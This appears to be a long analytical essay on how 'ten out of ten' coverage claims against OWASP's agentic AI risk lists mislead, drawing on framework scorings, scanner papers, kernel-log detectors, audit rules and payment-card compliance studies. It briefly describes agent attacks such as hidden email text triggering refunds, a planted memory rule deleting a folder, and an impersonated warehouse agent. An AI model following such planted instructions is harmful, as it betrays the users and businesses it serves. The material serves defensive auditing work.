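*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's agentic guidance scored highest, covering 126 threats (65.3%), including those on which its guidance is only moderate. It gives specific guidance on 28 of the 193 (14.5%).

They used a three-point scale and set 2 as the minimum average they expected. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, as their averages suggest, OWASP's average is

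(28 × 3 + 98 × 2 + 67 × 1) / 193 = 1.80

so even the leading framework falls short of their minimum. The 65.3% also doesn't belong to the ten-category list alone. Nguyen and colleagues scored a suite of five OWASP documents, including a longer threat taxonomy and a set of controls for developers. A vendor whose tool follows only the ten categories can't borrow the figure.

The threshold matters even more for the accountability framework of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which scored "moderate" on 79 items and never higher. If these are 79 of the 193, the framework covers 41% at the lower threshold and 0% at the higher one. One of the threats is approval fatigue, where people get so many requests that they approve them without reading. The GAO framework is relevant to this threat because it calls for human supervision, which gives an auditor grounds to demand a better approval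 process. But it has no technical controls, so an engineer would learn little from it about how to build that process.

The paper's abstract also states that no framework achieves "majority coverage of any single category". This contradicts the 65.3% figure if both use the same threshold, because a framework that covers at most half of each category covers at most half of the total. Most likely, the 65.3% includes moderate guidance, while "majority coverage" requires specific guidance. A framework with specific guidance on 14.5% of all threats could easily be below half in every category. "Majority coverage" could also mean an average score of at least 2. The abstract doesn't mention a change of threshold, so readers could get opposite impressions of OWASP's work depending on which statement they see quoted.

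### Where the 193 threats came from

Nguyen and colleagues started with an 86-chapter description of how multi-agent systems work. They had a generative AI model propose threats to each component, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the first round, and the team revised or removed threats that were redundant, wrongly described or out of scope. The abstract attributes the validation to "domain experts", but the method section describes only this reviewer.

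A model can list threats that a person would miss, but it can also produce them much faster than one reviewer can judge whether they are distinct or likely. The denominator of a coverage score depends on both judgments. For example, two entries under different headings describe nearly the same threat, in which suggestions in an editor run tools without showing the user. A framework that addresses it could get credit twice.

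The 193 "main" items seem to be headings with more detailed threats beneath them, and they vary widely in size. One heading about user interfaces has two threats, while the numbering under one workflow heading runs past 120. The 65.3% score counts each heading equally, since it is 126 divided by 193. The list also mixes familiar problems, such as approval fatigue, with much more speculative ones, such as compressing tool descriptions until a dangerous tool resembles a harmless one. Nguyen and colleagues planned to sort threats by whether attackers already use them, which could provide better weights.

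The selection also puts NIST at a disadvantage. The team prompted the model to explain how each threat differs from those that NIST and others had already documented for single AI systems. That makes sense in a search for new threats, but the team then scored NIST's own documents against the result. NIST could get little credit for threats it had already dealt with, because the prompts had steered the model away from them.

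An auditor of a single agent working alone should therefore not treat 65.3% as OWASP's coverage of that agent's risks. A company already running agents might choose different guidance based on these scores. OWASP's guidance scores highest for the design phase, but a US Department of Defense toolkit scores highest for development and operation.

### Why one scanner found so much Tool Misuse

Developers of testing tools face the same choices when they write detection rules. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that examines an agent's Python code and configuration files without running the agent. An early release produced the 617 findings that Nian and colleagues report in six open-source projects, 64% of them under Tool Misuse. They disclose that the scanner is their own.

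The paper on the scanner describes a version with 57 rules. Supply chain risks have ten, and Tool Misuse and Identity and Privilege Abuse have nine each, so three categories account for about half. But the scan of six projects used release 0.15.1, which had an older mapping from rules to OWASP categories. The tool's web page, agent-audit's *Security linting for AI agents*, gives a full count for the release after that, 0.16.0:

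| Category | Rules | Example of what they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | 4 | User's text pasted into the agent's instructions |
| Tool Misuse | 9 | Tool input that reaches a database or the command line |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse | 4 | Background programs with too many rights |
| Supply Chain | 5 | Tool servers from unverified sources |
| Unexpected Code Execution | 3 | Code that runs without a sandbox |
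| Memory Poisoning | 2 | Unchecked text saved to memory |
| Inter-Agent Communication | 1 | Messages between agents without encryption |
| Cascading Failures | 3 | No limit on how many steps an agent takes |
| Trust Exploitation | 6 | Critical actions without human approval |
| Rogue Agents | 3 | No kill switch or monitoring |

The counts add up to 40, although the page advertises 49 rules mapped to these categories.

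Tool Misuse has 9 of the 40 rules, or 22.5%, so the number of rules can't by itself explain its 64% share of the findings. Some rules also match far more code than others. One flags tool functions that accept text from the model without checking it, which Nian and colleagues describe as the default way developers write them. A rule like that can match hundreds of times, while the rule about messages between agents can't match anything in a project with only one agent.

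The scanner's confidence settings also give more weight to flaws in tools. In the version Zhang and colleagues describe, a flaw in a tool function starts with a confidence of 0.90 and a flaw in an ordinary function with 0.55. A finding needs 0.60 to count as a warning, so the same flaw can be a warning in a tool function and only a note in an ordinary one. This is sensible because an attacker who influences the model can influence what it sends to a tool, but it makes tool problems more prominent in any count of warnings.

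The results also depend on the code being scanned. When Nian and colleagues used a later release of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, they got 680 findings. Automatic triage dismissed 615 as probable false alarms, mostly about privileges that the project gives its extensions on purpose. Of the remaining 65, 58 were in the supply chain category and none were in Tool Misuse.

Those 58 findings include passwords and keys written into the code, direct access to a Mac's password store, and a setting that gives administrator rights without a password. Based on OWASP's category names, many auditors would file them under Identity and Privilege Abuse. If the scanner's makers changed the mapping to match, OpenClaw's main problem would appear to move from one category to another even though its code hadn't changed. The six-project scan used an older mapping, so its 64% is hard to compare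 with later results.

### Ten out of ten, and 95% of what?

Zhang and colleagues report that the scanner covers "10/10" OWASP categories and has a recall of 95%, meaning that it found 40 of the 42 known flaws in a set of 22 samples. They built the set themselves, with groups for code injection, the configuration of tool servers, and data and login problems. No group is specifically about cascading failures or rogue agents, so the recall figure doesn't show that the scanner finds 95% of the problems in all ten categories.

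Their comparison with other scanners uses two denominators. Semgrep found 10 of the 42 flaws, or 23.8%. Bandit found 11 and missed 26, so its reported recall of 29.7% is out of 37. Bandit's result probably comes from an older version of the set, since a total of 37 also fits the recall figures on agent-audit's page for release 0.16.0. If Bandit found none of the other five flaws, its recall out of 42 would be 26.2%. The difference is small, but readers can't see it from the percentages alone.

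The scanner's score of ten out of ten also reflects which categories its rules address. It gets credit for Agent Goal Hijack because it looks for risky code, but Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't carry out prompt injection attacks, so its results don't show a buyer whether a hostile email would succeed. In release 0.16.0, encrypting messages between agents satisfies the only rule for communication between them, but an agent can still send a false message over an encrypted connection.

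### A claim about presence

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 agent sessions, with and without attacks, for *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They tested whether logs from the kernel, the core of an operating system, reveal attacks that don't show in the agent's messages. These logs record what programs do, such as opening files and sending data.

King and colleagues compared their attacks with 25 OWASP categories, ten from the 2025 LLM list and fifteen from a separate catalogue of agent threats. They count eleven categories as "represented", three as partly covered and eleven as out of scope. A category is represented if at least one type of attack in the data belongs to it, which they describe as "a claim about presence rather than exhaustive coverage". They give a reason for each category they leave out. For example, they exclude cascading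 hallucinations because they consider them a reliability issue, and identity spoofing because it requires login systems they hadn't built.

Even here, the reported coverage depends on whether partially covered categories count. The abstract includes three of them in its total of 14, which gives 56% coverage. The stricter count in the appendix excludes them, which gives 44%.

Some attacks also count for several categories. Of the 12 types of attack in the data, the one that tricks an agent into running commands counts for four categories. It is the only type that represents two of them, excessive agency and unexpected code execution. Attacks that use up resources are the only type that represents two other categories. Without these two types, the number of represented categories would fall from eleven to seven.

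Two categories can get the same tick even when one has much more evidence than the other. King and colleagues report 508 successful attacks that steal credentials or data, but only 35 that tamper with logs or plant something lasting in the agent's memory. Three of their 17 attack scenarios produced no successful attacks because the agent refused to carry out the harmful step.

A detector's score depends on whether it trained on the families of attack used to test it. One of King and colleagues' detectors, which used both kinds of evidence and trained on every family, ranked an attack session above a session without a successful attack 98.8% of the time. When they left a whole family out of the training data and tested the detector on that family, the average fell to 85.0%. A buyer who sees only the first figure would expect too much from the detector against new kinds of attack.

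### A rule for every category

Giving auditors a procedure for each category can make their labels easier to check. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, do this with Agent-BOM, which turns the record of an agent's work into a graph. Its points are things like goals, memories, tools and decisions, and its arrows show how one led to another. They wrote one audit rule for each of OWASP's ten agentic categories, and every rule has the same four parts. In one of their test cases, the rule for Tool Misuse works like this:

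1. Start at the tool call. Its input is a command to delete the agent's working folder.
2. Trace backwards. The command came from the agent's long-term memory, where an attacker had planted it as a fake maintenance rule.
3. Trace forwards. The folder is gone.
4. Check the conditions. The input was dangerous, an untrusted source influenced it, and the damage went beyond the task, so this is Tool Misuse.

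A second auditor can repeat these steps on the same graph, and if the two auditors disagree, they can find the step where they first differed. This is an improvement on having two people choose labels from a list of names. But Li and colleagues don't test how often auditors agree, and some conditions still need judgement, such as whether a goal has undergone "semantic deviation".

The rules also apply only one interpretation of each category. If an agent deletes the wrong folder because it misread a name, steps 1 and 3 look the same, but there may be no untrusted source or abnormal feedback to find in step 2. The rule would then return no violation, even though the Agent Incident Registry's definition of Tool Misuse includes such accidents. Li and colleagues exclude ordinary model errors from their scope.

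The Rogue Agents rule is even narrower because it requires both a fault in the agent's own configuration, such as a malicious prompt, and evidence that the agent spread its behaviour to others. Replit's coding agent, which OWASP uses as an example of a rogue agent, would not meet the second condition because it acted alone.

OWASP's Human-Agent Trust Exploitation category is about agents that persuade people to approve harmful actions. The Agent-BOM rule for this category instead checks for an agent that trusts unverified input and skips human confirmation. In the test case, one agent accepts another's instruction as a user's preference, and no person is persuaded of anything. An audit could therefore record the category as covered without examining whether the agent misleads people.

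Li and colleagues cover all ten OWASP categories with four attack scenarios. Two scenarios are labeled with two categories each, and the other two with three each. Combining categories in a test is reasonable because they overlap, but "ten risks detected" would sound like much more evidence than "four attacks traced". Because all four scenarios are attacks, the test also can't measure how often the rules would flag harmless work.

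Analysts can add rules for risks outside OWASP's list. For example, a rule for actions on the wrong target could start at a deletion, trace back to what the user requested and forward to what was lost, and report a violation if the two don't match, even when no attacker is involved. But somebody has to notice the gap first, and an audit team that already has a rule for each of OWASP's ten categories has little reason to look for other risks.

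### Questions for anyone who claims ten out of ten

A reader who sees "covers 10 of 10 categories" can learn a lot from the answers to a few questions:

- **Which ten, and from which edition?** OWASP has two current lists of ten, and a code can change meaning between editions.
- **What did a category need to earn credit?** It could be a paragraph of advice, a rule that matches risky code, an attack that somebody tried, or an attack that the tool caught.
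- **How much is behind each category?** Coverage that rests on one rule or one test is fragile, especially if the same test also counts for three other categories.
- **Does the test match the category's definition?** Its name alone won't settle this.
- **Can this agent have the problem, and what would it cost?** A supplier's score for agents in general can't answer this.
- **What did the scorer leave out?** Accidents deserve a specific question, since a set of tests can consist entirely of attacks, as InjecAgent's does.
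- **Who chose the test cases?** A tool's makers will tend to think of the flaws they wrote rules for.

A tool can cover every category in a risk taxonomy and still stop few attacks. Suppose a taxonomy has ten categories with eight known variants each, and a tool tests for one variant per category and catches it 80% of the time. The tool covers all ten categories but only 10 of the 80 variants, or 12.5%. If attacks are spread evenly across the variants and the tool catches none of the others, it will stop 10% of attacks.

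## What field studies of compliance audits found

Coverage scores matter more once fines or lawsuits depend on them. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, report fines of $5,000 to $100,000 a month for companies that break the payment card industry's security rules, and up to $1 million a day for operators of North American power systems. Choi (2025), in *NISTs Software UnStandards*, describes an Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they implement suitable controls, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

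Researchers have studied this kind of pressure in payment cards, tax records, electricity and healthcare. None of these studies involved AI agents, but several of the problems they found could easily occur in an agent audit.

### Problems that remain under perfect compliance

Stevens and colleagues looked for what could still go wrong if an organisation obeyed every word of a security standard. They studied three US standards, IRS Publication 1075 (which protects federal tax information), PCI DSS (the payment card standard) and CIP 007-6 (one of the rules for the electric grid). At least three researchers read each standard line by line, and the team found 148 problems across the three.

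| Standard | Controls | Problems | Of these, high or extremely high risk | Problems per 100 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax information | 309 | 81 | 15 | 26 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 8 | 5 |
| Electric grid | 79 | 21 | 5 | 27 |

Stevens and colleagues call the grid standard the strongest of the three, both qualitatively and quantitatively. It has the fewest problems but also the fewest controls, and its rate of problems per control is slightly worse than the tax standard's. That rate isn't a fair measure either, since one standard may use ten controls to cover what another covers in one.

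Many of the problems are missing steps. The tax standard doesn't require checking that a backup is clean before restoring it after an attack, so technicians could reinstall the attacker's software. It also requires an inventory of devices but no comparison with the devices that should be there, so a rogue computer could be recorded as legitimate. An agent auditor would make the same mistake by accepting a complete list of an agent's tools without asking whether the agent should have all of them.

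Four compliance experts then judged 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36, called 10 plausible and rejected 3. An expert could confirm a problem only if they had seen it or its consequences in a real organisation.

The experts confirmed 36 of the 49 problems they reviewed, or about 73%, but that rate can't be applied to all 148 because the 49 included 25 of the 28 most serious problems and only 24 of the other 120. The rate also varied widely between experts. Those for tax and payment cards confirmed 35 of 40, while the grid expert, who had helped write the grid standards, confirmed one of nine and called seven plausible. He pointed out that other documents in the same family fill some of the gaps, whereas the researchers had assessed each standard alone. The study didn't measure how often any of these problems led to a breach.

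The study's assumption that people follow standards literally is more realistic than it sounds. All four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, which NIST insists is not their purpose. In early 2018, three auditors used the tax standard this way at New York City Cyber Command, which had spent about four months preparing.

New York had already dealt with some of the gaps on its own. A board reviewed every change to its systems, and an alarm went off when anyone connected a new device, though the standard required neither. Such additions are common enough that Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues made them the subject of a second study, *Above and Beyond* (2022). An audit that credits only listed controls can't distinguish New York from a city that does the minimum.

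### When a safeguard costs points

Two of the payment card rules that Stevens and colleagues examined add extra checks only for companies that have a particular safeguard, such as automated monitoring. Companies without the safeguard aren't subject to those checks, so they can't fail them. The researchers rate this as a low risk because these two safeguards matter little, but the same design could do more damage in an agent audit.

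Suppose an audit template has 20 rows, and three of them cover how well people review an agent's actions before approving them. A developer whose reviewers approve everything without reading it fails only those three and scores 17 out of 20, or 85%. If the developer removes the approval step, the three rows no longer apply and the score rises to 17 out of 17, or 100%, even though the agent no longer has any human check.

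The grid expert said fines create a similar problem. Operators hesitate to add a machine that stores security logs, partly because they could be fined over one more device. The regulator also fines companies for violations they find and report themselves. He thinks this discourages companies from looking for problems or sharing what they learn.

Inspection deadlines also affect when companies make repairs. A payment card assessor told the researchers that companies often put off repairs until 30 to 40 days before an inspection, then assign one or two people to them full time. Auditors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, and attackers breached it that November. The breach shows that a certificate doesn't guarantee security even two months later, but one case can't show whether certified companies do better or worse than others.

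Problems in a standard can also last for years because nobody has the job of receiving complaints. The researchers tried to contact the IRS nine times in three months and got only automated replies. Organisations that catalogue software flaws turned them away because a standard isn't software. The payment card working group was more responsive and changed one rule. Almost half of the problems in the IRS standard were in a section copied from old versions of SP 800-53, which NIST had since updated twice.

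### A flawed shop and six scanning services

Most shops that take card payments online have to pass regular security scans. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's slide deck *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, a shop must pass a scan at least every three months and must resolve all medium and high vulnerabilities to pass.

In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) tested whether scanning services apply the rule. They built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They ordered scans from six services, fixed only what each service demanded, and counted the flaws that remained when that service certified the shop.

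| Price per year | Approved by the card council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $2,995 and $495 (two services using one scanning system) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $236 | No | 16 | 20 |
| $804 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. Even after the best scan, an attacker could have typed database commands into the login forms and had the shop run them. Flaws like this are hard to detect from outside, and the shop's records show that the scanners did test for them.

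It is harder to excuse a service that found a serious flaw and certified the shop anyway. All six noticed that the shop's database accepted connections from the internet, which should mean automatic failure under the council's guidelines. Only two required a fix. Rahaman and colleagues suggest a reason: a strict service may lose customers to a lenient one. Their experiment can't show that this was anyone's motive, but the incentive is plain enough. (The body of their paper faults five of the six services for departing from the guidelines, and the abstract faults all six.)

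The researchers also scanned 1,203 real shops and report that 86% had at least one flaw that should have stopped them from passing. One test accounts for much of that figure, because 63% of shops lacked a check on scripts loaded from other sites. The researchers also assumed that the shops had passed their scans, because banks require it, but couldn't confirm this for each shop. Some shops may have changed their software since their last scan. The rarer findings are more worrying. Fifty-nine shops left a database open to connections from the internet, and 169 didn't redirect visitors to an encrypted page.

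Small shops usually need no on-site audit, so the rest of their assessment is a questionnaire they fill in themselves. The longest version for merchants has 340 questions. Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could check the answers to 31 of them, or 9%. They found no direct legal penalty for false answers, though card companies may fine a shop if a breach later exposes its non-compliance.

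### How an awareness list became a requirement

OWASP published its first Top 10, on web application security, in 2003. OWASP describes it as primarily an awareness document, but acknowledges that organisations have used it as a de facto standard from the beginning.

The payment card rules show how a list like this becomes binding. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2018) has ten numbered entries on coding flaws, several of which, such as injection and cross-site scripting, also appear in OWASP's lists. It calls the ten a "minimum baseline". But a company that chooses to have its public web applications assessed, instead of installing a protective filter, must ensure the assessment covers all ten. An auditor can therefore insist on those entries but would find it harder to insist on any others.

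One of the ten entries reduces this problem by covering any other flaw that the company's own process has ranked as high risk, so a newly discovered danger has a place on the list without a new edition. This helps only if the company notices the danger and ranks it honestly. OWASP's agentic list has no equivalent entry.

The next major version of the card standard cites OWASP's Top 10 by name several times, according to SC Media, a trade publication. SC Media also calls the list the optimal framework for testing web applications, but OWASP considers it the "bare minimum" for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OWASP recommends its longer Application Security Verification Standard, whose requirements are testable.

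Customers have put the OWASP Top 10 into their orders for penetration tests. *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), by the security firm NVISO, advises against asking for a test "according to the Top 10". The categories have grown so broad that half of them now cover more than 30 types of weakness each, so a tester could fulfil the order as written by trying only one type in each category.

Vendors also use the OWASP Top 10. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 2025* advertises automated repairs "mapped to" the list. HCL Software sells a scanner that can sort its results by Top 10 category, according to its *OWASP Top 10 2025 report*, or by payment card requirement, according to its *The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS)*. The same flaw can therefore appear in two reports for different readers, which is convenient and harmless unless someone adds the reports together and counts the flaw twice.

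OWASP says it is "simply untrue" when a vendor claims that a tool covers its whole Top 10 list. A scanner can't judge whether a system has an insecure design. It may detect that a program keeps no security log, but finding out whether anyone responds to the log takes interviews and records of past incidents. The card council's *Requirement 6.6 Code Reviews and Application Firewalls* similarly tells companies to confirm that a tool can test for common web flaws before they rely on it. A guest on a Pivot Point Security podcast (2020) said that nobody building applications that "can kill people, or run the economy" should use the Top 10.

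These objections apply just as well to the agentic list, since a scanner can't tell whether people read what they approve.

The PCI Security Standards Council's current *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) pairs requirements with separate objectives, a feature that agent auditors could copy. For example, a company must remove test accounts before a system goes live, and an assessor checks its policies and watches how it does this. The objective is that test accounts "cannot exist in production environments", so an assessor who finds one on a live system knows the company has missed the objective, however good its policy is.

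### Catalogues in everyday risk work

Organisations also use lists to assess their own risks without an outside auditor. In *Check, Check, Check, We Got Those*, Bergström, Lundgren and colleagues (2023) examined the use of such catalogues in information security risk management.

A shared catalogue can make assessments more consistent. If two teams assess similar control towers with the same catalogue, their manager can compare the results and ask why only one team considered stolen passwords. However, both teams can still miss the same threat.

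*Information security risk management tools in the air traffic management domain* describes interviews with 17 security practitioners about the tools for this work, which range from spreadsheets and document templates to dedicated software. Few earlier studies had examined how people use such tools or what the tools need to do. Interviews can show what practitioners want, but not which threats none of them has thought of.

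### Whether mandated controls reduce breaches

The evidence so far is mostly about what audits miss. A flawed requirement can still be much better than none, and several studies suggest that security controls help. Their effect is hard to isolate, though, because careful companies are more likely to have both certificates and few breaches.

A small example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose half of all companies are careful and have a 2% chance of a breach each year, while the other half are careless and have a 10% chance. Four fifths of the careful companies get a certificate, compared with one fifth of the careless ones, and the certificate itself does nothing. Then

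certified: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

uncertified: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%

Certified companies have 57% fewer breaches, and the certificate has prevented none of them.

The British government reports a larger gap for Cyber Essentials, its certification scheme for five basic kinds of control, such as prompt software updates. Organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. In the example above, the gap would be only 80% even if every careful company had a certificate and no careless one did. The controls themselves therefore probably cause some of the gap in Britain, unless careful and careless organisations there differ even more than in the example.

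Verizon investigates payment card breaches, and it wrote in its 2015 compliance report that in ten years it had not found one company that was fully compliant when it was breached. This is weak evidence for the card standard, because full compliance is hard to sustain. Suppose a company keeps each of 851 controls working 99.5% of the time, and lapses in different controls are unrelated. All the controls would be working at once only about 1% of the time (0.995⁸⁵¹ ≈ 0.014). Investigators who look closely at almost any company will therefore find a lapse, whether or not it contributed to a breach.

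Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, deal with selection much better. US states passed breach disclosure laws at different times, so the researchers could compare each state before and after its law with states that had not yet passed one. They estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. But these laws require companies to disclose breaches, not to follow a list of controls, so the result is better evidence for publishing agent incidents than for certifying agents.

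*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that healthcare organisations that invested in security before a failure had fewer failures later, but that the benefit was smaller when outside rules had forced the investment. One possible reason is that organisations that invest voluntarily spend money where they know they are weak, while those forced to invest spend it on what the rules cover. Organisations that invest voluntarily may also be better run.

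Mandates seem to speed up repairs. US federal agencies must fix flaws on a government list of known exploited vulnerabilities by set dates. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Bitsight, 2024) found that these agencies met the dates more often than organisations that were free to ignore them. Comparing repairs of the same flaws removes one source of bias, but federal agencies differ from companies in many ways. The comparison also doesn't show whether staff spent less time on unlisted flaws as a result, which is the main worry about risk lists for AI agents.

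### What carries over to agents

Certificates for agents are new. AIUC became public only in 2025, so even a complete record of losses at certified companies would cover a short period. A company choosing an agent today can't rely on a certificate as it would on an insurer's long accident record.

Rahaman and colleagues' method would work well for studying agent audits. Researchers could build an agent with known faults, including some that can cause harm without an attacker, and submit it to several certifiers. They should record the faults each certifier missed separately from those it found but accepted, because better testing would help only with the missed ones.

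One test is usually enough to find an open database port because the port stays open, but an agent may fail on only some attempts. If an agent obeys a hidden instruction in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries it once will see nothing wrong 95% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs 59 attempts, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A certifier that tested agents the way scanners test websites, with one attempt per category, would pass many agents that fail regularly in use. An agent's behaviour can also change overnight when the developer switches to a new model, so testing every three months may be too infrequent.

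The incentives may differ as well. The card council writes the rules, approves the scanning services, and can remove those that perform badly. AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, and issues the certificates. This gives AIUC more reason to be lenient than the card council has, because it loses a certificate when an agent fails. But AIUC also planned to combine certification with liability insurance, and an insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a strong reason to find them first. How strict AIUC's certificates are may depend on how much of those losses AIUC, or an insurer it answers to, bears.

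## Ways to report findings that reveal gaps and repeated counts

Auditors can't do much about a certifier's incentives, but they decide how to report their findings. A few changes to these reports would make a risk list's gaps and repeated counts easy to see while keeping the list useful as a reminder. Most of these changes have precedents in software security, so the evidence for them comes from that field, not from audits of agents.

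### One audit and two reports

Suppose a shop has an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. A second agent at the warehouse tells it when returned goods arrive. An auditor finds eight problems and labels them with categories from OWASP's list of agentic AI risks.

| Finding | What the auditor established | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Hidden text in an email makes the agent refund an order outside the return period | ASI01, ASI02 |
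| R2 | A customer who claims to be a manager gets a refund above the normal limit | ASI02, ASI03 |
| R3 | A false note in the agent's memory leads it to approve a customer's later claims | ASI01, ASI02, ASI06 |
| R4 | A currency add-on from an unverified source can run commands on the server | ASI04, ASI05 |
| R5 | The agent's confident summaries lead staff to approve refunds without checking receipts | ASI09 |
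| R6 | An outsider can pose as the warehouse agent and report a return that never arrived | ASI01, ASI03, ASI07 |
| R7 | The agent refunds the wrong customer when two have similar names | None |
| R8 | The agent rejects valid claims because it reads 3 April as 4 March | None |

Six findings have 13 labels in total, or about 2.2 each, close to the Agent Incident Registry's average of 2.14. The auditor could report the results in two ways.

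| | Report that counts labels | Report that counts findings |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | "13 issues in 8 OWASP categories" | "Eight findings, two unmapped" |
| R7 and R8 | Absent | Described like the others |
| Headline count after the developer fixes only R3 | 10 issues | Seven findings, two unmapped |
| Headline count after the developer fixes only R7 | 13 issues | Seven findings, one unmapped |

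The first report makes six problems look like 13 and leaves out two others. It also gives the developer three times as much credit for fixing R3 as for fixing R5, and none for fixing R7, which could easily do the most damage in everyday use.

Whether R7 is unmapped depends on how the auditor reads Tool Misuse. This auditor reads it as excluding honest mistakes, but the registry's definition would include them. The report should state which reading the auditor used, because the other reading would change the headline to "one unmapped" even though the agent hadn't changed.

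### Dividing a finding among its categories

Some readers will still want totals by category. The auditor can give each mapped finding a weight of 1 and divide it equally among its categories, so a finding with *k* categories adds 1/*k* to each. Alternatively, the auditor can count only each finding's main category. Kumar and colleagues' registry allows this because it stores each record's dominant category first.

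| Category | Labels | Divided weight | Main label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | 3 | 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 7/6 | 1 |
| Tool Misuse (ASI02) | 3 | 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 4/3 | 0 |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) | 2 | 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 | 1 |
| Supply Chain (ASI04) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Memory Poisoning (ASI06) | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
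| Trust Exploitation (ASI09) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **13** | **6** | **6** |

With divided weights, the total equals the number of mapped findings and falls by one whenever the developer fixes one. A separate row for the two unmapped findings brings the total to eight.

Divided weights are a poor guide to priorities, though. Trust Exploitation outranks Identity and Privilege Abuse here only because R5 has no second label, and adding one would halve its weight. Counting only main labels gives Tool Misuse a total of zero, although three findings involve it. Neither total should appear without the list of findings beside it.

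### Searching before opening the list

In the fault-tree experiments, people mostly failed to notice what a list left out, so auditors could start an audit before seeing the list. They could watch the agent handle ordinary claims and ask the staff who correct its refunds what goes wrong. R7 and R8 would probably come up in those conversations. The auditors could then use the list to check for anything they had forgotten.

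The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes open-ended red-teaming as a way to explore new risks, with the advantage that testers can adapt to the system. It also warns that finding nothing doesn't show that the risk is low. The results depend on the team's members and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use.

Open searches are hard to compare, whereas a buyer can at least put two completed OWASP lists side by side. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of published exercises, found that the exercises had no defined scope or common way of reporting results, and that the follow-up repairs were often vague. Auditors can make open searches easier to compare by reporting the hours spent, the testers' backgrounds, and the access and instructions they were given.

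Auditors can also record whether they found each problem before or after they opened the list. If they found five of the eight before and three only afterwards, the buyer learns that both stages were useful. The comparison favors the first stage, because the easiest problems have already been found when the second begins, but keeping this record takes almost no extra work.

Open search takes hours that the auditor could have spent on known risks. Assigning each tester a different perspective may produce variety in less time. One tester could think like a thief, another like an honest customer with an unusual claim, and a third like the clerk who balances the accounts. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) reports a test of this approach with 60 professional developers at Bosch. Teams whose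 members read code from different perspectives found more distinct defects than teams with a checklist, at a lower cost per defect. These readers had procedures to follow, so the result supports dividing up the search more than searching freely.

### Naming the problem before its category

In software security, each flaw gets a CVE number, and analysts then label it with types of weakness from CWE, MITRE's catalogue. They can correct the type without losing track of the flaw. Kumar and colleagues copied this system for agent incidents, giving each one a number that they never reassign. They also record every decision to merge two reports into one, so that others can check the count.

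Galdon Clavell and colleagues write each finding once, tag it to a concept in the Eticas taxonomy, and generate the public summary, client report and regulatory submission from that one record. If every version shows the same identifier, such as R3, readers who compare them can see that they report the same finding.

Identifiers prevent double counting only if auditors agree on what counts as one finding. One workable rule is that auditors can merge two observations if the same repair would remove both. R1 and R3 both involve text that the agent shouldn't have trusted, but filtering incoming email would leave the false note in the agent's memory, so they are two findings.

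The best precedent for attaching categories is MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* (2024). CWE has over 900 weaknesses at four levels of detail, and MITRE marks every entry with one of four instructions:

- **Allowed:** analysts may use it to label real flaws.
- **Allowed with review:** they should read the notes on the entry carefully first.
- **Discouraged:** they should not use it.
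- **Prohibited:** they must not use it.

MITRE tells analysts to prefer the two most specific levels of CWE and never to label a flaw with a CWE "category", which only groups similar weaknesses. The rule covers OWASP's best-known list. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025*, the CWE entry for Broken Access Control, marks this use as "Prohibited". An analyst can group a flaw under that heading in a summary, but has to name the specific weakness first. MITRE's instruction applies to OWASP's web list, not its agentic one, but the same caution seems sensible there because "Agent Goal Hijack" is at least as broad as "Broken Access Control".

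Under the guidance, analysts should also label the cause rather than the consequence. "Missing authentication" describes a weakness, while "gain privileges" describes an impact and "unauthenticated remote attacker" describes a precondition. For R2, the cause is that the agent accepts a claimed job title without checking it. An engineer can learn much more from that description than from "Identity and Privilege Abuse".

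OWASP could add similar instructions to its agentic list. If it allowed ASI01 only where no narrower category fits, R3 would keep its memory label and R6 its communication label, but both would lose ASI01. The audit would then have 11 labels instead of 13.

MITRE recommends checking each label with a colleague who has slightly different skills, so every finding takes a second person's time. Even with instructions, analysts may label findings poorly, and MITRE concedes that they don't yet identify root causes accurately at scale.

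### A public register of findings that fit nowhere

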